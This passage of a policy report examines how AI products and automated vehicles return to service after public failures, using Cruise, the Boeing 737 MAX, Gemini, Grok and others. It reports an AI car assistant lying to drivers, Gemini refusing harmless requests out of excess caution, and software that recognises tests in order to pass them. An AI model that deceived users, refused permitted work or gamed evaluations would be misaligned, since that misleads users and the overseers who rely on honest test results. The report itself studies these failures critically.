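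Nolla's patients choose to sign up and can see a doctor instead. After a failure, their consent would mean little unless the company told them what went wrong and let them refuse without losing the service they already had. China's notice requires carmakers to explain each update and get the owner's confirmation, though a driver may agree without reading the explanation. Consent also shouldn't shift the cost of a failure to the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm.

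Supervision works well when the supervisor has time. A physician can spend ten minutes reviewing an acne prescription without the delay harming the patient. But according to preliminary findings, the Xiaomi driver took control only seconds before the car hit a roadside pole at 97 km/h.

Reversing a release protects future users but does not undo harm already done. Someone who gets a rash from a cream can stop using it, and a company can restore an old chatbot in minutes, but a person hit by a car cannot reverse the injury.

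Bystanders are the hardest case. A road worker behind a row of cones has not agreed to help test Waymo's software and can't opt out. The worker never agreed to share the road with learner drivers either, but the public accepts learners under rules that an authority sets, with a licensed driver beside them. A company whose system endangers bystanders should likewise need a public authority's permission for each stage, and should start with trained specialists at the wheel. A car entering a closed lane should trigger the company's stop rule, because waiting for an injury would use the road worker as a test subject.

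## Independent checks when the company is no longer trusted

A staged rollout protects people only if someone, usually the company, reports its results honestly. After a public failure, a reviewer may doubt the company's tests if they missed the fault. If the company hid or misdescribed the failure, the reviewer may doubt whatever it says about any test. Better tests can settle doubts about test quality, but they do little to settle doubts about the company's honesty while it still runs the tests and reports the results.

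Suppose a reviewer thinks a remedy has a 50% chance of working. The company then reports that the remedy passed a test that working remedies always pass and useless ones pass 10% of the time. If the reviewer trusts the report, the estimate rises to 91%. If the reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the company would report a pass whatever happened, the estimate rises only to 73%. More tests by the company barely help, since even a thousand reported passes could not raise the estimate above 77%. After the company's first report, a pass on an equally good test run by an outsider would raise the estimate from 73% to 96%.

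A company's own tests are no longer enough once it has misreported a serious failure. They may also not be enough when a company has been open but its fixes keep failing. Waymo itself reported that its cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and California still insists on reviewing the evidence before the cars return.

### Cruise and the San Francisco crash

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

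Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause. According to Cruise's summary, the software correctly detected and tracked the woman and the Nissan. But it misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the car did not register that it was already in the outermost lane. Cruise changed the software and recalled 950 cars in November, about five weeks after the crash.

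Cruise's account of the crash caused it much longer-lasting trouble. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). By the morning of October 3, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Staff briefed city, state and federal officials that day. They planned to play a 45-second video without explaining it, but in three of the four meetings a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing all of it clearly. Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging, and officials asked about it in only one meeting.

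Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, which requires reports one, ten and thirty days after such a crash. It had given a paralegal the main responsibility for preparing them. Hours after staff had the full video, Cruise was still showing journalists a version that stopped just before its car hit the woman.

On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after finding that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said it had learned from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise then stopped its cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives, cancelled its expansion plans and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

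| Date | Obstacle | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California suspended the driverless permits | Safety and candour |
| November 2023 | Recall of 950 cars | The software's response to a collision |
| June 2024 | $112,500 penalty from the California Public Utilities Commission | Candour |
| September 2024 | NHTSA consent order and $1.5 million penalty | Incomplete crash reports |
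| November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department | A false report to a federal investigation |

The consent order ran for two years, with an option for a third. Cruise had to submit a plan for reporting crashes properly, meet regularly with NHTSA, and tell the agency how many cars it was running, how far they drove and whether a person was at the wheel.

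Cruise restarted cautiously in spring 2024, when its employees drove cars by hand in Phoenix to update its maps. In May the cars began driving themselves there with a person behind the wheel, and Cruise later added Dallas, Houston and two Silicon Valley cities. California had never suspended Cruise's permit for supervised testing. Cruise still had not resumed driverless rides when GM stopped funding the robotaxi programme on December 10, 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM cited growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand.

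Lack of candour alone does not explain Cruise's failure, since robotaxis were losing GM a great deal of money anyway. The penalties came to only about $2.1 million, but the lost year probably cost far more, and most of that year came after Cruise had corrected the software.

The two outside reviews were useful but not fully independent. Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and GM, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It interviewed no regulators and did not assess whether the cars were safe. A forensic search failed to show which video the DMV had seen. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and said it could not guarantee that the data were complete. Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation never established exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that night.

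Quinn Emanuel's review for Cruise concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. In November, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. The two statements don't directly contradict each other, because the law firm was writing largely about the spoken briefings. Still, anyone who relied on the company's own review would have had a less serious account of its conduct for ten months.

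### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, responded on November 7 by requiring pilots to use a revised emergency procedure until Boeing had a better solution. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft on March 13.

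The November procedure was an interim restriction that depended on pilots recognising the fault and reacting in time. In its review, the FAA (2020) decided that a safe flight must not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure. It required corrections for seven problems, including these:

- MCAS now compares two sensors, where one had been enough to trigger it.
- It can activate only once each time the nose rises too high.
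- It cannot move the tail so far that pilots lose control of the nose.
- A new monitor shuts down mistaken commands from the flight computers.

The monitor addresses a fault that had not caused either crash. Boeing and the FAA found it when they re-examined the whole system, and a review limited to the two accidents could have missed it. The fault was extremely unlikely, but it too would have required the pilots to react quickly.

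Boeing also had reason to expect closer scrutiny. In October 2019 it gave the government messages between two employees about their dealings with the FAA during the original approval. Boeing had found the messages months earlier, and the FAA was disappointed that Boeing had not handed them over at once (FAA, 2021). In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

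The FAA normally lets Boeing employees make some safety findings on its behalf. For the changes to MCAS it made all of them itself, which took more than 60,000 staff hours. It had airline crews try the new system, audited how Boeing developed the software and opened the design changes to public comment. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) also describes an advisory board with members from NASA and the Air Force, none of whom had worked on the original certification. Their independence mattered because the FAA was partly checking its own earlier work. Even so, Boeing did most of the testing. The FAA analysed more than 4,000 hours of the company's tests and spent about 50 hours on its own flight and simulator tests.

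The FAA lifted the grounding on November 18, 2020, after 20 months, but before flying the MAX again, airlines had to install the changes, test the sensors on every aircraft and put pilots through new FAA-approved training. Regulators elsewhere made their own decisions. The FAA also issued the *airworthiness certificate*, the final confirmation that an individual aircraft is safe to fly, for each new MAX itself. Before the crashes, Boeing had been able to issue these certificates.

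### A cap on production

On January 5, 2024, a door plug panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. The aircraft was nearly new, so the FAA must have issued its airworthiness certificate itself. That independent check at the end of the production line did not catch the missing bolts, which belonged behind an interior panel.

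The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. On January 24 it approved an inspection that would let each of them fly again, but it refused to let Boeing expand MAX production until the agency was satisfied that the quality problems "are resolved" (FAA, 2024). The first of these aircraft carried passengers again within days, but Boeing could make no more than 38 MAX aircraft a month during the freeze, which lasted 21 months.

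This is a simple freeze on expansion. An airline could inspect an aircraft's door plugs in a few hours, but the FAA needed much longer to judge whether the factory would keep producing sound aircraft. A similar rule for chatbots would have let Grok return to X in July 2025 but kept it out of Tesla's cars until someone had examined how xAI tests its changes.

A six-week audit found problems in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing and handled parts. The New York Times reported that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 checks. The FAA gave the company 90 days to write a corrective plan, then reviewed its progress every week with Boeing's leaders, according to FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). The plan included six measures, which Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* sets out:

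- the share of employees proficient in core skills
- hours spent redoing faulty work that came from suppliers and Boeing's own parts plants
- shortages of parts
- hours of rework per aircraft in final assembly
- jobs still unfinished when an aircraft leaves final assembly
- quality problems found shortly before delivery

None of these measures counts accidents, which is sensible because lost door plugs are so rare that years without another would reveal little about the factory, whereas unfinished jobs and rework occur every day. The weakness is that Boeing collects the figures, and neither it nor the FAA has published the levels it had to reach. Hamilton, writing in the trade press, complained that Boeing announced improvements with little data to support them.

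For much of 2024 the cap had no practical effect, because investigations and a strike kept production well below 38. Boeing reached that rate only in the second quarter of 2025. According to American Machinist's *FAA Keeping Cap on 737 MAX Rate* (2025), Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, then predicted an early increase, and the FAA's acting head replied that there was no current plan for one. The FAA raised the limit to 42 that October, after inspectors had reviewed the production lines. Boeing prepared for the increase using performance goals it had set with the agency, according to Yamat and Funk's *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (2025).

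In May 2026 Boeing completed the FAA's review for building 47 planes a month. According to AviationPros, Boeing's CEO, Kelly Ortberg, wanted to raise the monthly rate by five at a time, about six months apart. By September Boeing was building 47 a month, but not yet consistently, because it could not make wings fast enough. It wants to reach 52 in 2027, which will require a new production line in Everett, Washington.

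The FAA is reviewing Boeing's new 737 line in Everett separately, even though Boeing has built the same aircraft for years in Renton, 40 miles away. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, reported on November 23 that the agency had added the 737 to the Everett factory's production certificate. Boeing still had to complete an audit before it could deliver aircraft from the line or speed up production.

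The FAA also gradually restored Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks for some aircraft. The FAA (2026) announced that after eight months it had found comparable production quality whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates, and that Boeing would resume issuing them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, 2026.

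Alternating weeks allowed a good comparison, because Boeing and the FAA judged aircraft from the same factories over the same months. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and knew the FAA was watching, so its inspectors may have been unusually careful. The FAA's announcement also includes no counts of the problems each side found. An AI company and an outside tester could copy the design by taking turns approving updates, with a third party checking a random sample from both.

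### Forms of outside checking

| Form | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's review | Can demand records and refuse permission | Often depends on the company's own tests |
| Third-party audit | Brings in specialists quickly | The company usually pays and controls access |
| Published test data | Anyone can reanalyse them | The company may choose flattering tests |
| Safety case open to challenge | Exposes the assumptions behind a claim | Can turn into paperwork |

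A regulator's review is the strongest of these checks after a company has failed to be candid, because lying to a regulator can be a crime and the regulator can keep the product out of use. But the regulator still needs enough staff and the will to press the company. The accident investigators who examined the door plug concluded that the FAA had been ineffective in making Boeing address "repetitive and systemic" problems in how it removed parts. Those problems had persisted even though the FAA was already watching Boeing closely.

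Letting a company choose and pay its auditor can distort the audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly put some of 473 factories under a different system. The researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories also polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment, but it suggests that a company whose AI has failed should pay for the audit without choosing the auditor.

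Limited access is a particular problem for audits of AI. In April 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, cautioned that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and only with simple tools. An auditor who can only type questions into a chatbot can find failures but can't establish their cause. An auditor would have needed the deleted instructions and the old model to check xAI's explanation of Grok's July posts.

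Accurate test data can still be misleading. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official laboratory tests because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions during it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed this by driving two of the cars on ordinary roads, where they emitted 5 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. A chatbot company could get misleading results without meaning to cheat if its engineers already know the test prompts, so outsiders should choose some of the prompts and keep them secret.

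A safety case, which vehicle standards already call for, gives critics specific steps to challenge, but writing one does little to guarantee safety. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Its safety case was about a year old. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the maker, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and that an independent adviser had failed to check the work properly. Most people involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. A safety case needs a critic with time, full access and some reward for finding flaws.

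When the public no longer trusts a company, the most useful combination is probably a regulator that decides on deployment, a tester chosen by the regulator, and public failure counts. In California's review of Waymo, a regulator makes the decision but has not published a standard of proof.

### Trust without better reliability

Companies often respond to a failure with an apology, an explanation and a promise. Experiments with robots show that such statements can restore some trust even when the robot has not improved.

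In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), 319 people took part in a simulated office evacuation. A robot guided them badly, then asked them to follow it again in an emergency. An apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust the robot had no effect right after the mistake. Each could restore trust when the robot offered it while asking people to follow, even though they had seen no evidence that its navigation had improved.

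People may trust a faulty machine even without an apology. In a 2016 experiment by some of the same researchers, a robot led participants to a meeting room, navigating poorly for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit, although they could have left the way they came in.

Trust is harder to repair with words after repeated mistakes. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a simulated robot that made three mistakes while handling boxes. After each one it apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to improve. None of these fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, and denial worked worst.

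These experiments lasted minutes, and participants had little to lose. Real harm can damage trust for much longer. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that repairing or withdrawing a failed AI system does not automatically restore an institution's legitimacy. The paper reports no experiment, but it describes how the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, after the authority had stopped using the system. That year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

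For a deployment gate, returning users and favourable surveys are poor evidence that a remedy worked, because they measure reputation, which an apology can change quickly.

Candour may not be the best way to regain users' trust. In *Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023), 341 people online drove a simulated car to take a friend to hospital. The car's assistant falsely warned them of police ahead to keep them to the speed limit. Afterwards it gave one of five responses, and none fully restored trust. A plain "I'm sorry" that did not admit to any deception did best, perhaps because people took the false warning for an ordinary error. Among people who learned from the apology that the assistant had lied, explaining why it lied worked best. A company that cares mainly about its users' trust may therefore gain by apologising vaguely, which is a good reason to give someone outside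 the company access to the logs.

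## How long AI products stayed withdrawn and what brought them back

Companies have brought withdrawn AI products back after anywhere from a day to ten months, usually without needing anyone's permission. The known cases are only weak evidence that longer withdrawals lead to better repairs, partly because companies used the time so differently. They therefore give only weak support for a deployment gate that simply requires a minimum wait.

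### Google, Microsoft, Apple and a talking bear

In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot produced historically absurd pictures of people, including racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Google stopped it from generating images of people on February 22, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. The next day Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range made no sense, and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. He promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back. Michigan Public reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also promised staff better launch processes and *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system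 fail.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, said that month that the feature should return within a few weeks, but it took six months. On August 28 Google announced that Gemini would again generate pictures of people, using a new image model, Imagen 3. At first only paying subscribers could use the feature, only in English, and it would not produce realistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children. Google said it had improved its tests but gave no failure rates. Because Google had replaced the model, better pictures would not have confirmed Raghavan's explanation of what went wrong with the old one.

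Google never fully withdrew AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. It released them to all US users on May 14, 2024, and within about ten days people were sharing answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock every day. On May 30 Google announced more than a dozen changes, including showing AI Overviews for fewer kinds of search and relying less on satire and forum posts. Google also said that fewer than one in seven million searches with an AI Overview had produced content that broke its policies. An answer can be false without breaking a content policy, so this figure doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong. Google extended the feature to six more countries that August. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading health information, and Google removed some of them.

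On June 13, 2024, five days before its planned release, Microsoft postponed Recall, a searchable record of everything on a PC's screen. Researchers had found that an early version kept text from the screen in an unencrypted database, which malicious software could copy. The version Microsoft released on April 25, 2025, encrypted its snapshots of the screen, stayed off unless the user turned it on, and made users confirm their identity before opening it. Microsoft described the new design in detail and said an outside firm had tried to break into it, but did not publish the firm's report. Journalists still found Recall saving some credit card numbers that its filter should have caught.

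In December 2024, an Apple AI summary of phone notifications falsely attributed to BBC News a report that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a US health insurance executive, had attempted suicide. After the BBC complained, Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps, in test software on January 16, 2025, and for the public on January 27. Apple restored them for the public on September 15 in its yearly iPhone software update, but users had to turn them on after reading a warning that a summary might change a headline's meaning. Apple published no error rates, and the warning mostly leaves checking to the reader.

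Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, returned the fastest of these products. On November 13, 2025, the US consumer group PIRG reported that the bear had told testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual fetishes. FoloToy suspended sales within days, and OpenAI, whose model the bear used, suspended the company's access. By late November the bear was reportedly on sale again, after what FoloToy described as a week of testing and stronger safeguards. A company can run thousands of simulated conversations in a week, so the quick return does not prove that the fix was poor. But FoloToy published no results, and PIRG had found that the bear's safeguards weakened as conversations went on, which short tests could easily miss.

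### Grok's image editing and the national blocks

In December 2025 xAI let all X users generate and edit images with Grok. Many used it to undress women in real photographs. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimates that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of Grok images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

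xAI narrowed the feature in two steps. On January 9, 2026, it limited image generation on X to paying users, but people could still use the separate Grok app without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On January 14 X announced restrictions meant to stop Grok from undressing real people, as Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports. Grok would no longer make sexualised images in public posts, and X would add further limits in places where such images were illegal, without naming the places.

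By then two governments had blocked Grok. Indonesia announced its block on January 10, according to Ang's *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (2026), and Malaysia followed a day later. Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) reports that regulators in both countries said the existing controls were not preventing fake pornographic images. The Philippines blocked Grok on January 16.

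The Philippines was the first of the three to restore access, after five days. xAI, Grok's developer, had told the country's cybercrime agency that its platform would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Officials also carried out a technical assessment, but accounts differ on when. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) places it before the ban was lifted, while Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in PHL after safety fixes* (2026) places it before the ban was imposed. An assessment before the ban would have examined the faulty product, though Daily Tribune also quotes officials as saying they had checked xAI's safeguards.

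Malaysia lifted its block on Grok after 12 days. Its regulator had met X's representatives, and X then "confirmed" that the required measures were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The Sun Malaysia notes that the regulator did not specify the measures.

Indonesia lifted its block on Grok after 22 days and was the most explicit about its terms. X wrote to the communications ministry promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter enforcement and an incident response procedure. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes ministry official Alexander Sabar calling the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". The ministry said it would keep checking the measures and block Grok again if it found violations. That is a reasonable way to supervise a product after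 its return, but it left most of the checking until people were already using Grok again.

Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the kind of test a regulator could have required. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28, after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, so other developers had already found ways to prevent such images.

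Grok's compliance fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The reporters also found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing the earlier flood of images. The restrictions worked much better there than in private conversations with the chatbot. X applied different limits in different countries, so the tests don't show what Grok would have done in Manila or Kuala Lumpur.

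The dispute over the remedy lasted all year. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found such images still on Grok's platform. This is weaker evidence about the remedy than the reporters' tests, because old images may stay online after a generator stops making new ones. In November Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. According to Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026), Virginia alleges that X's January statements about its safeguards were misleading, because the separate app and website could still produce the images. Virginia also alleges that charging for the feature "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026). The company, which has renamed xAI as SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly to tighten protections. The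 European Commission opened an investigation of X on January 26 and had not decided the case by early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law had mentioned Grok.

### The holds side by side

The table adds five cases from earlier sections. The number of days runs from the start of the hold to the first return, even if only some users got the product back.

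| Product | Failure | Hold | Return | Days | What changed | Evidence published | Who decided | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | May 2024 | None; limits announced May 30 | Never fully withdrawn | 0 | Fewer searches covered, less satire and forum content | One rate, for policy violations | Google | Yes, misleading health answers |
| GPT-4o update | Apr 24–25, 2025 | Apr 28, 2025 | Apr 29, 2025 (older version) | 1 | Older version restored | Two explanations, no test results | OpenAI | Unclear; the update did not return |
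| Grok on X and in Teslas | July 8, 2025 | July 8, 2025 (X) | July 12, 2025 (X; first release in cars) | 4 | Instructions removed, new model | Explanation, no failure rates | xAI and Tesla | Partly; "MechaHitler" answers soon returned |
| Grok's images | From late Dec 2025 | Jan 10 (Indonesia), 11 (Malaysia) and 16 (Philippines), 2026 | Feb 1, Jan 23 and Jan 21, 2026 | 22, 12 and 5 | Limits on image editing | Promises, no failure rates | National regulators | Yes, in US and British tests |
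| FoloToy's bear | Nov 13, 2025 | Mid-Nov 2025 | Late Nov 2025 | About 14 | Stronger safeguards, by its account | None | FoloToy | Unknown |
| Waymo on freeways | May 18, 2026 | May 19, 2026 | June 25, 2026; public rides later | 37 | New software, better closure data | Recall filings, no test results | Waymo | Yes, from October |
| Gemini's images of people | Feb 2024 | Feb 22, 2024 | Aug 28, 2024 | 188 | New model, narrower use | Description of tests, no failure rates | Google | None widely reported |
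| Apple's news summaries | Dec 2024 | Jan 16, 2025 | Sept 15, 2025 | 242 | User's choice, with a warning | None | Apple | None widely reported |
| Microsoft Recall | June 2024 | June 13, 2024 | Apr 25, 2025 | 316 | Encryption, identity check, off by default | Detailed design, no outside report | Microsoft | Partly; card numbers still saved |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Oct 2018 and Mar 2019 | Mar 13, 2019 | Nov 18, 2020 | 616 | Flight software and pilot training | Regulator's full review | FAA, then other regulators | No further MCAS crash |
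| Cruise's driverless cars | Oct 2, 2023 | Oct 24, 2023 | Never without a driver | None | Collision software | Two outside reviews | California; GM ended the programme | Untested |

### Longer holds and recurrence

Longer holds appear to go with fewer recurrences. Among the six cases with a fairly clear outcome, the failure came back after the three shortest holds (AI Overviews, Grok's images and Waymo) but not after the three longest (Gemini, Apple and the 737 MAX). If the length of a hold had nothing to do with recurrence, this split would occur one time in 20. Counting the two partial recurrences, Recall and Grok's return to X, as full ones raises the chance of a pattern at least this strong to about 7%.

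This is suggestive, but the length of the wait may have mattered little. Companies also made bigger changes during the long holds. Google replaced an image model, and Boeing redesigned its flight software. Larger repairs usually take longer, and the repair itself may prevent the next failure. Several of the products were also re-released to fewer users or with fewer capabilities, which reduces the number of failures even if the fault remains.

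People also looked harder for some recurrences than for others. Reporters retested Grok with the kind of request that had made it fail, and US law required Waymo to report safety defects. Nobody was required to count misleading Apple summaries. "None widely reported" may therefore mean that the summaries improved, or that people who had read Apple's warning stopped complaining.

### Returns with and without a regulator's agreement

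The cases don't show that companies return sooner when they need nobody's permission. The seven holds that companies ended themselves lasted from 1 to 316 days, with a median of 37 (Waymo). Regulators took 5, 12 and 22 days to let Grok back and 616 to let the 737 MAX fly again. Cruise never resumed driverless rides. The three Grok decisions concerned the same failure and should probably count as one case, which leaves too few cases involving regulators to estimate a typical delay.

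The length of a withdrawal seems to depend much more on what the regulator asked for than on whether a regulator was involved. Malaysia accepted X's confirmation, whereas the FAA examined the changes to MCAS. A regulator that accepts a letter can act faster than a cautious company. The hold on Anthropic's Fable 5 was also short, but it concerned one demonstrated attack, which is a much smaller question than whether an aircraft is safe.

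Commercial pressure probably matters too. Microsoft could postpone Recall without taking anything away from existing customers, and few people buy an iPhone for its news summaries, but a small toy maker loses income every day its toys are off sale.

### Narrower products on return

Most of the companies restricted the product before or during its return, the clearest pattern in the table. Google restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people for subscribers only, Apple and Microsoft left their features off until users turned them on, and Waymo reopened public freeway rides one area at a time. Boeing limited how often and how strongly MCAS could act. Grok, by contrast, expanded to Teslas.

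Narrowing a feature helps most when it removes the use that failed. If Gemini doesn't generate pictures of children, it can't produce an offensive one. Limiting a feature to paying users is much weaker. When xAI did this on X, fewer people could use the feature to undress strangers in photographs, but subscribers' requests were no less likely to succeed.

A product that returns in a narrower form also produces less evidence. Complaints may fall only because people use it less, so the company needs to check the failure rate per use before it widens the product again.

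### A larger set of responses, without durations

Eleven famous cases are a poor sample of AI failures. Popchanovska and colleagues took 9,705 entries from three collections: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from a monitor run by the OECD. They used one news article per entry. A language model listed the responses each article described and found none in 2,803 of them. A formatting error removed nine more records, and the model classified the remaining 6,893, giving each up to five labels.

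The 32 labels fall into eight categories. Four come from an earlier MIT classification of safety measures and cover governance, technical safeguards, operating procedures and transparency. The other four are new and cover restrictions on the system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial. The model assigned 23,994 labels, of which the most common was incident investigation, with 2,250. Depending on the collection, 20% to 25% of records included a restriction on the system, 34% to 45% legal or regulatory action, 13% to 16% a financial or market measure, and 3% to 4% a denial.

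These shares describe news coverage, so restrictions may be more common than the figures suggest. A lawsuit is public once it is filed, but a company may withdraw a feature without telling anyone. The model can also label a record based on the wrong product. It gave a restriction label to a record about ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons, because the same article mentioned Apple's suspension of news summaries. In a check of 300 records, though, the model's labels matched each of two human annotators' labels more closely than the annotators' labels matched each other.

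The classification cannot fill the gaps in the table because it does not record how long restrictions lasted or whether the failure came back. Popchanovska and colleagues leave recurrence and recovery time to future work. Without dates, a brief pause gets the same label as a permanent withdrawal. In one of their cases, the technology site CNET told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, after errors were found in many of them, and by February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

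### Why time alone is not evidence of repair

The 11 cases became known because journalists or regulators paid attention to them. They probably exclude chatbots that small companies withdrew and never restored, and faults that engineers corrected before the public noticed. The harms also range from a false headline to 346 deaths, so there is no reason to expect a phone feature to stay withdrawn as long as an aircraft.

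The length of a hold depends on which return date is used. Apple restored its summaries in test software on July 22, 2025, eight weeks before the public release, so its hold lasted either 187 or 242 days. Waymo's hold would also be longer if measured to the return of public rides.

A fault does not go away with time. Nobody uses the product during a complete hold, so the days themselves add no evidence about its failure rate. A company may spend the time testing, or waiting for a new model or the next scheduled release. Apple's return coincided with its yearly software update, which may explain part of the eight months. Microsoft spent the last five of Recall's ten months running previews for volunteers, whose use of the product could produce evidence.

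A gate should therefore specify how much testing a company must do, and the hold should last as long as that testing takes. A minimum wait makes sense when a test has to run for a certain period. For example, a company has to observe weeks of use to find out whether a toy's safeguards weaken over weeks of conversation with the same child.

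## Setting the evidence bar against the cost of delay

More testing almost always produces more evidence, so someone has to decide when a company has tested enough. In the meantime, people go without a product that may help them. Waiting is worth it as long as

fall in failure probability × harm of a failure × exposure > benefit lost by delay

The fall in failure probability is the amount by which further testing and correction reduce the chance of failure in each use. Exposure is the number of uses before the company would have found and corrected the fault anyway. The benefit lost is the benefit the product would have provided during the delay, minus the harm that even the corrected product would have done in that time.

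US law on vehicle defects uses much the same factors to judge whether a risk is "unreasonable". Those listed in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) include how useful the product is, how exposed people are to the hazard, how severe and likely the harm is, and whether the maker could feasibly remove the hazard.

### Two invented assistants

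Suppose two in-car assistants have each just failed in public. One only talks, and its typical failure is an offensive or useless answer. The other can operate the vehicle, and a few of its failures cause serious injuries. Each company could test for another week. If it released now instead, it would need four weeks of public use to find and correct the remaining fault.

| | Talks only | Operates the vehicle |
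|---|---|---|
| Requests per week | 1 million | 1 million |
| Failure probability now | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Failure probability after another week of testing | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| Failures prevented over four weeks of use | 200 | 3.2 |
| Average harm per failure | $20 | $500,000 |
| Harm prevented | $4,000 | $1.6 million |
| Benefit lost per week of delay | $50,000 | $200,000 |

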